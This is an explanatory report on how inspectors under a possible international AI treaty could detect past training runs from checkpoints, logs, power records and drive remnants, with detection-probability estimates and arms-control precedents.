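# What evidence of past AI training survives until inspectors arrive

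## What a training run leaves behind and what an inspector needs from it

An international agreement could limit how much computation a company or state may use to train an AI model, with inspectors visiting data centers to check compliance. Inspectors who visit periodically will often arrive after the training run they are looking for has finished. What they can establish then depends on what evidence the run left and what the data center's operators have since done with it.

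A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A run starts with random weights or with those of an earlier model. The training program feeds in a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, calculates which way to adjust each weight, and adjusts them all. It repeats this many thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

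AI chips, which are data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100, do this arithmetic. A large run needs thousands of them, linked by a fast network because they must keep exchanging results. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it performs, counted in FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice, perhaps 40% of that peak goes into the model's own arithmetic, a share that engineers call utilization. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), or about a month on a thousand chips and three days on ten thousand.

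### What an agreement might require

The simplest rule is a ceiling on the FLOP used in a training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is strict, since by the draft's own figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the rate above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

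*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible rules: duties to test models regularly for dangerous capabilities, to disclose how much computation went into them, to stop developing a model that poses unmanageable risks, and to restrict models built for military purposes. The rule affects what an inspector has to find. A reliable total of the computation may be enough to check a ceiling, but a rule about training data or military specialization requires evidence of what the chips computed.

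*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and verification schemes. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (visits that another party can demand when it suspects a violation), and four require an authority's approval before training starts. Inspections need little new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor anything continuously. The draft treaty would go further, initially giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

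It is less clear whether occasional visits can reveal past training. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), data center inspections would probably require chips that keep activity logs in order to detect unauthorized training runs. If that is right, an inspector visiting an ordinary data center today would have little evidence to work with.

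### Where the diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no agreement providing for such inspections is in force. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for their draft did not yet exist, and talks between the United States and China have since produced something much more modest.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the White House version on both points. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report to the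 other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports his remarks and mentions a further meeting in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen,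 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a duty to declare data centers or a right to visit them.

### Known data centers only

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such an agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Evidence left at a declared site is relevant only to the first job. The search for hidden sites has its own methods and literature. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could evade an agreement by putting undeclared clusters under the sea.

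That search may well be the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first of the three to become unmanageable as dangerous training requires fewer chips. They cite a catalog by the research group Epoch AI, covering only large, publicly visible sites, that located the facilities of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. What follows assumes that the inspector knows where the data center is and roughly what it contains.

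### One run, from first job to finished model

Suppose an operator, the company or state that runs the data center, has ten thousand AI chips. An engineer submits a job to the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to users. The scheduler records who submitted the job, how many chips they requested, and when it began. The training program then loads its data and starts a separate log of the run's settings and the model's error at each step.

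Within minutes of a training run starting, the chips draw close to full power. The site's and the utility's electricity meters register the load. The cooling plant moves the heat outside, where a thermal camera on a satellite may detect it. Monitoring software samples the temperature and activity of every chip. Counters inside chips, drives and server controllers increase, and the transistors age a little.

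With thousands of chips running, something breaks fairly often, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, usually with the extra data needed to resume. After a failure, the scheduler restarts the job from the latest checkpoint and adds another entry to its records. When the run ends, engineers test the final weights and copy them to the machines that will serve users, perhaps at another site. They may also delete most of the old checkpoints to free up space, so much of the evidence can disappear without anyone meaning to hide it.

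An agreement could require records that ordinary training does not produce. One is the hash commitment, a short code computed from a record and handed over early so that inspectors can detect any later change to the record. Another is the weight snapshot, a copy of part of the weights taken from a chip's memory at a random moment, with its hash kept for inspectors.

The table lists what the run leaves. A content trace shows what the chips computed; an activity trace shows only that machines were working.

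| Trace | Where it sits | Who holds it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and checkpoints | Storage drives and backups | Operator or its customer | Content |
| Training program's own log | Files on storage drives | Operator or its customer | Content |
| Scheduler and monitoring records | Databases on management servers | Operator | Activity, plus labels that users typed in |
| Usage counters | Chips, drives and server controllers | Operator | Activity |
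| Chip wear | Transistors of the chips | Operator | Activity |
| Electricity records | Site meters; databases of the utility and grid operator | Operator; utility and grid operator | Activity |
| Satellite and thermal images | Image archives | Imaging companies and governments | Activity |
| Hash commitments | Code with the inspector, full record with the operator | Both | Depends on the record |
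| Weight snapshots | Operator's storage, with a hash for the inspector | Both | Content |

Inspectors can also learn about a training run from people who remember it. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors interview developers and audit their documents, and Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programs as separate layers of verification. How much these methods reveal depends on how many people knew of the run and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it, so the methods supplement the traces in the table but cannot be counted among them.

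### Three tests for a trace

An inspector first needs a trace of the run to survive until the next visit. A trace's lifetime is how long it stays readable after the run ends. In the worst case, the run ends the day after inspectors leave, so the trace must last for the whole inspection interval (the time between one visit and the next). The notice period also matters. If the operator learns of a visit several days before inspectors reach the machines, it can erase within hours a trace that would otherwise have lasted for years.

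An inspector also needs the trace to distinguish forbidden from permitted work. Data centers have many legitimate reasons to run AI chips hard, such as answering users' queries with a finished model (inference), training below the ceiling, or scientific simulation. If forbidden training would leave the same trace as these uses, an inspector can conclude only that the site was busy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would likely be difficult to classify a chip's work from measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive.

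The remaining test is custody, meaning whether the trace is outside the operator's control. If only the operator has held a record between the training run and the inspection, it is about as reliable as the operator's word, unless something the operator doesn't control corroborates it.

Existing traces tend to fail at least one test. A complete checkpoint of a large model is excellent evidence of what the chips computed, but it sits on the operator's own drives, and the operator can delete it with a single command. The utility's meter data may last for years beyond the operator's reach, but they don't show which model, if any, the electricity helped to train. Every trace in the table that an outsider holds without a special agreement is an activity trace. This is the main reason for designing new records such as hash commitments and weight snapshots.

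### Erasing, falsifying and explaining away

Some violations involve no concealment. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from honest but non-compliant ones, where an operator declares its work and hopes that nobody notices the missing approval. Inspectors can catch these by reading the declaration carefully. An operator who wants to hide a run has three ways to deal with a trace that would reveal it.

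Erasing evidence means removing it, for example by deleting checkpoints, wiping a drive, or taking out a server along with its counters. The inspector can notice the gap only if she knows what should be there.

Falsifying a record means replacing it with a false one, such as an edited scheduler entry or an invented training log for a smaller run. This leaves no gap in the records, so the inspector has to find a contradiction between the false record and another one that the operator forgot or could not reach.

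Explaining away means leaving the trace intact but giving a false explanation for it. For example, an operator might admit that its chips ran at full load for three weeks, as the meters correctly show, but claim that customers sent an unusual number of queries. Copies held by outsiders protect against erasing and falsifying, but not against a false explanation. To check the explanation, an inspector needs evidence of what the chips computed. The inspector could, for instance, ask for the declared work and rerun part of it to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call this method "a tall order" because it requires computers that both sides trust with the operator's secrets.

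### When a missing record is itself a violation

An agreement can discourage operators from erasing records by requiring them to keep certain ones. If a required log is missing, the inspector doesn't have to prove what it contained, because its absence already breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues describe the same logic for a party that refuses to cooperate. Other parties may presume that it has committed a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and the agreement can define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

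Some records will go missing even at honest sites, because drives fail and software updates corrupt databases. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on part of the site, a temporary pause of the chips, and partial penalties. The penalty for missing records also has to be large enough to deter operators from losing them deliberately. An operator that faces only a reprimand for losing a month of logs will lose them if they would expose a forbidden run. The duty to keep records also has to cover records whose absence an inspector can recognize, such as a continuous series of entries for every chip on a list drawn up at an earlier visit.

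### Why it is harder to prove that nothing happened

An inspector may need only one discovery to show that a forbidden run took place. A checkpoint from a model far above the ceiling, together with its training log, would be enough, even if all other evidence had disappeared. But to show that no such run took place, she has to rule it out for every chip and every hour since the last visit. Finding no checkpoint proves very little, because a careful violator would have left none.

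The usual answer is compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the inspector verifies the declarations, and together they add up the hours. If the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run, no such run can have happened at that site. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks: that the declared work took place, that it met the rules, that no declared chips did undeclared work, and that no hidden chips exist. Showing that someone did *not* do something generally requires all four, and a rational violator will target the weakest.

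Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, at the 700,000 chip-hours calculated above, uses about 3% of them, so an inspector whose estimate of the site's total work is off by 5% could miss the run entirely. At a site with a hundred thousand chips, the share falls to 0.3%. Higher ceilings make a run easier to detect, while faster chips make it harder. The operator can also hide chip-hours by declaring that a permitted job took 100 hours when well-written software would have finished it in 80. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable utilization among the open research problems for this reason. The operator can also spread one run across several sites, using unaccounted chip-hours at each.

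## How long training runs last and how often inspectors can come

The size of a training run determines how many chip-hours it needs, but the operator can spend those chip-hours quickly or slowly:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, 100,000 such chips together perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 500,000 chips, it takes about 6 days.

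Current chips are much faster. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision for its Rubin chip, which cuts the same run to about 7 days on 100,000 chips and 35 hours on 500,000. Training with less precise numbers is faster still. At 8-bit precision the peak is 17.5 × 10^15, and 100,000 chips would need about 40 hours if they still reached 40% utilization, which is optimistic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts lower-precision operations in full, so an operator who uses them finishes sooner but can't perform more operations before reaching the ceiling.

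Training runs near that treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP finish within hours. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 Rubin chips. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, those chips would reach the ceiling in a little over four hours.

The formula assumes that every chip works from the first hour to the last, but real runs don't always use every chip throughout. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose main training phase used 235,000 chip-hours on up to 512 A100s, the generation before the H100. With all 512 chips working throughout, that phase would have taken 19 days, but it lasted about 23.

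### Frontier runs grow longer while runs of a fixed size shrink

Developers seldom publish how long training took. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria, and only two releases met the criterion for development duration. Some of the other reports gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but not in enough detail to meet the criteria on computation. One of the best-known figures, for GPT-4, comes from a leak. Transformer, a news site, cites data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days.

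The main data series on run length is based on estimates for just 38 models. Epoch AI took language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training computation when they came out, and found that their training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.2 a year.

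Training runs probably can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer that starts a very long run is committed to the methods it has at the start, so beyond some length it would do better to wait for better chips and algorithms and then train faster. Epoch AI estimates this limit at 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, though the date is very uncertain (range August 2025 to September 2029). A related Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumes a limit of one year and estimates that runs will reach it in 2029.

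Inspectors may not benefit from longer frontier runs, because a violator doesn't have to match the frontier and a run of any fixed size gets shorter each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, more and faster chips (and any gains in utilization) must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. At that rate, a run that takes 90 days on this year's frontier cluster would take about 25 days on next year's, 7 the year after and 2 the year after that.

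Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If OpenAI had used all its chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP, the run would have taken about 28 days in 2023, a week in 2024 and less than two days in 2025. A company with customers to serve would not do this, but a government that had decided to break an agreement might. If an H100 is equivalent to three A100s, as the researcher quoted by Transformer estimates, the GPT-4 run would take about two days on 100,000 Rubin chips at 16-bit precision.

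The supply of chips is growing a little more slowly than it was. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An agreement could slow this growth further by restricting chip production, but the chips already installed would run as fast as before. Better algorithms also help a violator. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a model of a given ability needs about a third of the FLOP it needed a year earlier.

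### Where a run starts and ends

*EngGPT2* also shows why "the duration of the run" can be ambiguous. The 23 days of pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, were followed by 7 days of further training on 64 chips, 20 hours of training on long texts, and about 10 days of post-training, which adapts a model to its intended uses. Pre-training used over 90% of the chip-hours but little more than half of the days. An inspector who arrived during post-training would have found 16 to 64 chips training a model that had earlier used 512.

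A growing share of post-training at the frontier is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The attempts are inference, and the operator can run them on different chips from the weight updates. Much of a site doing this training therefore looks as if it were serving users. Developers can also repeat post-training for as long as they keep a model in use, starting each round from the previous round's weights, so training may have no obvious last day.

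The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. An agreement also has to specify how to add up successive rounds of training. Otherwise, an operator could reach 10^24 FLOP in slightly more than a hundred rounds of just under 10^22 FLOP, each too small to need reporting.

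Training runs can also be paused and resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models while it tightened security, and a larger planned run that was still on hold in August. A violator could likewise pause a run during an inspection. The chips would sit idle or switch to permitted work, but the operator would need a checkpoint to resume, so at least one copy of the weights would have to exist somewhere during the inspection.

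That copy could be at another site, and so could part of the run. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Splitting a run leaves less evidence at each site but gives inspectors more places to find it.

The size of a training run depends on what counts as part of it. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 counts only each model's final training run. By that measure GPT-5 took less computation, but it probably took more if experiments are included. An inspector looking for a forbidden project would have reason to count the experiments, since they may leave traces weeks before the main run begins.

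### The chance that a visit comes in time

Let D be the length of the run, R the trace lifetime and I the inspection interval. An inspector can find the trace from the start of the run until R days after its end, a window of D + R days. D includes pauses if the trace survives them, as a checkpoint does. If the trace exists only while the chips are working, like a high reading on a live power meter, D counts only the days they work.

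Suppose inspectors come at regular intervals and the operator starts the run without regard to their calendar. The next visit is then equally likely to fall on any day of the coming interval. The chance that at least one visit falls inside the window is

P = min(1, (D + R) / I)

The cap of 1 applies when the window is at least as long as the interval, because a visit must then fall inside it.

Now suppose that visits come at random, independently of one another, with an average of I days between them. The expected number of visits inside the window is (D + R) / I, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of none as exp(−(D + R) / I). The chance of at least one is therefore

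P = 1 − exp(−(D + R) / I)

Suppose a training run lasts 29 days and inspectors visit once a year on average. If a trace vanishes when the run ends, the chance that a visit happens while the trace exists is about 8%, whether visits are regular or random. If the trace lasts another 180 days, the chance is 57% with regular visits and 44% with random ones. Random visits do worse because they sometimes bunch together and leave a long gap. The table also covers a two-day run and other trace lifetimes, all with the same average of one visit a year.

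| Trace lifetime | 29-day run, regular visits | 29-day run, random visits | 2-day run, regular visits | 2-day run, random visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 8% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 16% | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| 180 days | 57% | 44% | 50% | 39% |
| 365 days | 100% | 66% | 100% | 63% |

These are upper limits because they assume that inspectors who arrive in time always find and understand the trace. If they do so only half the time, a 57% chance from a single visit falls to 29%.

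If a trace lasts half a year, shortening the run from 29 days to 2 reduces the chance of detection only modestly. With no lasting trace, the same change cuts that chance by a factor of about 15, and inspectors would have to make about 125 random visits a year to have an even chance of catching a two-day run in progress. A long-lived trace gives good odds with far fewer visits, but if random visits average one a year, a 95% chance of detection still requires a trace that lasts about three years. This is because the period in which a visit would find evidence must be three times the average time between visits.

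### Operators who know the schedule

The figures for regular visits hold only if the operator ignores the inspection schedule, but an operator planning a violation will time the run around it. It can start the run the day after the inspectors leave. If D + R is shorter than I, the trace disappears before they return, and the 57% in the example falls to zero. To catch this operator with yearly visits, inspectors need a trace that lasts at least I − D after the run ends, which is 336 days for a 29-day run and 363 days for a two-day run.

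Visits at random times remove this advantage. If a visit is equally likely every day, the operator can't use the date of the last visit to predict the next, and the 44% holds whenever the operator starts. Many compromise schedules lose this property. If inspectors come once each calendar year on a random date, an operator visited in February knows they won't return until January. A yearly quota of inspections has the same flaw once the inspectors have used it up.

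However, a random date helps little if inspectors announce it far enough ahead. With three days' notice, an operator can keep its checkpoints and training log until the announcement and then delete them, so these traces count as zero in the formula. A run in progress also counts as zero, because the operator can stop it in minutes and switch the chips to permitted work.

Inspectors planning visits should rely only on traces that the operator can't remove within the notice period, either because removal takes longer or because someone else holds the record. A treaty with a notice period of a few hours may in practice give the operator days, because inspectors still have to arrive, present their papers and negotiate which rooms they may enter.

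### What existing treaties allow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its timetable on how quickly a violator could use the material. Its timeliness goal is to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a violator must first extract, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

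For AI, the comparable period is from the start of training to the first dangerous use of the model. A one-month detection goal would roughly suit a 29-day training run. If the run took two days, inspectors working to that goal would report their finding after the model had been in use for weeks.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages about 2.3 per facility, or one every 160 days, although the agency concentrates on the more sensitive sites. If inspectors visited a data center every 160 days, there would be an 18% chance of a visit falling during a 29-day training run and a 1% chance of one falling during a two-day run. The IAEA can tolerate such gaps partly because its cameras and seals keep working between visits.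 The isotopes in nuclear material also provide a physical record of its past, and data centers have no close equivalent.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, mainly to count missiles and warheads and to confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons. Wasil and colleagues consider this small number of highly structured visits a suggestive precedent for inspecting data centers. Inspectors had to give 32 hours' notice before they arrived in the country, and they named the site only after arrival. Nobody can dismantle a missile silo and hide the remains in that time, so the notice did little to weaken the inspections. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar visit, but 32 hours is ample time to delete files that contain evidence of past training.

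Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It may then take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter. While they wait, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. Those 120 hours are long enough for 500,000 Rubin chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP run at 16-bit precision, with more than three days left to remove evidence. Monitoring vehicles helps prevent someone from removing drums of chemicals, but it would not stop them from sending a trained model out over a network.

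No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically failed to use this kind of right when a great power backs the violator. The researchers propose that unusual patterns of computation trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

Some treaties put inspectors on site permanently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Permanent presence cuts the interval between inspections, I, almost to zero and gives the site no advance notice. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a missile of known dimensions, whereas a resident inspector in a data center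 sees racks of identical machines and cannot tell by looking whether they are training a model or running one.

### Whether periodic visits are enough

The case for periodic visits is mostly practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as deployable now, but cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that installing enough of those chips would take another 4 years. An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to work without the meters for much of its early years.

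*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classifies rules on data center computation as unverifiable if implemented today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Under one scheme it describes, data centers would get special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data center, which both sides had checked, would analyze sensitive records without revealing them. This assessment is compatible with the previous one, though the two appear to conflict. Inspectors could start visiting data centers next month, but their visits might not show whether anyone had broken a limit on training.

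Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backstop. They base this on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under these treaties, inspectors working for international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to another. The comparison shows what treaty organizations have preferred, but it is little evidence of whether the approach would detect AI training. A better argument for the approach is that no plausible number of visits would catch a two-day run in progress.

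Staffing also limits how often inspectors can come. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies. An inspectorate that needs inspectors who can read training code may struggle to hire enough of them for quarterly visits, let alone weekly ones.

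The ongoing access that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid long gaps between inspections. Inspectors from both the United States and China would also have to be present and give written approval before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, which would make it hard to disguise an approved run as something smaller. To detect an undeclared run on the same chips, inspectors would still need some way of telling what the chips are doing.

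If they have none, an agreement could require the operator to switch the chips off. Inspectors can check this much more easily than what a working chip computes, because a disconnected chip draws no power. They could also put a tamper-evident seal on the power connection. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's seals, each with a unique identifier, as a precedent for inspecting hardware. Inspectors would find a broken seal at their next visit, however far off, and advance notice would not help the operator unless it could forge a replacement.

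The obvious drawback is that everyone loses the permitted work the chips could have done. Scher and colleagues considered going further by decommissioning both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a dangerous run. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI models, and relied instead on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

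Switching off only some of the chips would be cheaper and still give inspectors more time. If an operator with 500,000 Rubin chips had to disconnect 90% of them, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision would take two weeks instead of a day and a half.

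## Model weights and checkpoints left on storage media

How often a training program needs to save checkpoints depends on how often the hardware fails. In an example from StorageNewsletter (2025), each AI chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every half hour. A single failed machine can stall the whole run. According to *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, a checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state, the random number generator state and some metadata.

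The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent adjustment signals and one of their squares. These usually take up more space than the weights. Training programs often calculate with 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each, and keep a second copy at 4 bytes each so that rounding doesn't swallow small adjustments. The two averages take another 4 bytes each. For a model with a trillion weights, that gives

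weights alone: 10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 TB

full checkpoint: 10^12 × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

Checkpoints can be larger or smaller than this figure. The experiments in *LayerCheck* (2026) used AdamW and included a 16-bit copy of the weights in each checkpoint, as above. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits that copy and gives 840 GB for 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. A storage benchmark described in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* uses 18 TB for a trillion weights, or 18 bytes per weight.

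An operator that saves 14 TB every hour for 90 days makes 2,160 saves and writes about 30 PB (30,000 TB). Large clusters may save more often. MLCommons gives the example of 16,000 chips saving every 9.3 minutes, with each save limited to 28 seconds to keep overhead below 5%. At that rate, the same run would write about 195 PB. Modern storage is fast enough for this. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that part of the Aurora supercomputer's storage can take a full checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights in under 10 seconds. Lockwood's (2025) analysis for the storage vendor VAST Data, *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, covered 85,000 checkpoints from real systems and found that even trillion-weight models typically need well under 1 TB per second of storage bandwidth.

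Hardly anyone would keep all 30 PB. The 100 TB file system in the *LayerCheck* experiments would hold seven of these checkpoints. If an operator keeps only the ten most recent hourly saves, each one lasts ten hours, and almost all the checkpoints are gone before the run ends.

### Where the copies are

During training, the weights are in the memory of the AI chips. To save them, the program first copies them to host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the chips, so that the chips can resume training. It then sends them in the background to a shared file system, a pool of drives that all the servers can reach. In the experiments in *DataStates-LLM* (2026), each chip contributed 10 to 15 GB to a checkpoint, and each server set aside 80 GB of host memory, enough to hold its four chips' data for roughly one checkpoint.

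Newer designs write less to the drives. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested on models of up to 40 billion weights, uses the memory of the same server and its neighbors to hold small records of what has changed since the last full checkpoint. It moves full checkpoints to permanent storage separately. Frequent saving therefore doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find many copies on drives, because whatever exists only in memory disappears when the power goes off.

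Engineers also copy promising checkpoints to object storage (cheap bulk storage for large files), and backup systems may copy them again. The final weights go to the machines that serve users. The table shows roughly how long each copy lasts if the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

| Location | What it holds | How long it lasts after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Current weights and optimizer state | Until the next job or a power cut |
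| Host memory | The latest save, or recent changes | Until the next job or a power cut |
| Drives inside the servers | Recent saves, if the operator uses them | Hours to weeks |
| Shared file system | The last few checkpoints | Days to months |
| Object storage and backups | Selected checkpoints and final weights | Months to years |
| Serving machines | Final weights | As long as the model is in use |

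Operators are most likely to overlook copies in backups, especially if another company runs the backup service. A deliberate violator would presumably turn backups off before starting.

### What remains after deletion

When someone deletes a file from a magnetic hard disk, the file system usually just marks its space as free. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, which may never happen if the disk is unused. Overwriting makes the data unrecoverable for practical purposes, though it may miss damaged areas that the disk has retired from use. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, knew of no public demonstration that anyone had recovered data in bulk from an overwritten hard disk.

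Solid-state drives behave differently because flash memory can't change data in place. The drive writes data in pages of a few kilobytes but erases only whole blocks, which contained 64 to 256 pages in the chips that Wei and colleagues studied. When a program changes a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to a fresh page and records its location. The old version stays in the flash, though the computer can't access it, until the controller needs space. The controller then copies the pages still in use out of a block and erases the block, which is called garbage collection.

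Drives also contain more flash than their advertised capacity, 6% to 25% more in the models that Wei and colleagues tested, and old data can remain in this spare area. The researchers wrote 1,000 small files to one drive, took it apart and found up to 16 stale copies of some files.

Their main experiment used 12 solid-state and USB drives. They filled each drive with a recognizable pattern containing serial numbers and checksums, then applied an erasure method. Next they dismantled the drive and read its flash chips directly with a device that cost $1,000 to build. After ordinary deletion, they recovered between 4.3% and 91.3% of a file's contents from the solid-state drives and 99.4% from a USB drive. These are minimum figures, because tests of other methods on the same drive may have overwritten some of the remaining data. None of 13 standard methods for overwriting a single file removed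 it completely in every trial.

Erasing whole drives worked better, but it sometimes failed. Eight of the 12 drives reported support for a built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased reliably, two did so only under certain conditions, and one reported success but left all its data intact. Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but about 1% of the data on one drive survived twenty passes.

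These results probably overstate an inspector's chances today. The drives date from around 2010, when support for the TRIM command was still new. The operating system uses TRIM to mark addresses whose data is no longer needed, and the drive's controller can then erase those pages when it is idle. Wei and colleagues thought TRIM had no reliable effect on data security, and how soon the controller erases the pages still depends on its software and how busy the drive is. But current systems send TRIM routinely, so remnants that once lasted until the drive filled up may now disappear soon after deletion.

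Training also overwrites its own deleted checkpoints. A 1 PB file system that receives 14 TB an hour receives data equal to its full capacity in about three days, so deleted checkpoints are unlikely to survive much longer than that while the run continues, except in spare areas. After the run, their survival depends on what the next jobs write. A shared file system also spreads each large file over many drives, so any one drive has only slices of a checkpoint.

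Reading flash chips directly destroys the drive, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If a share f of the drives hold recognizable remnants, the chance of finding some in a random sample of n drives is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5% of the drives hold remnants, dismantling 60 gives a 95% chance of finding some. Losing 60 drives may be acceptable at a site with thousands, but only if the inspector can read the data on them.

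### Encryption and the NIST standard

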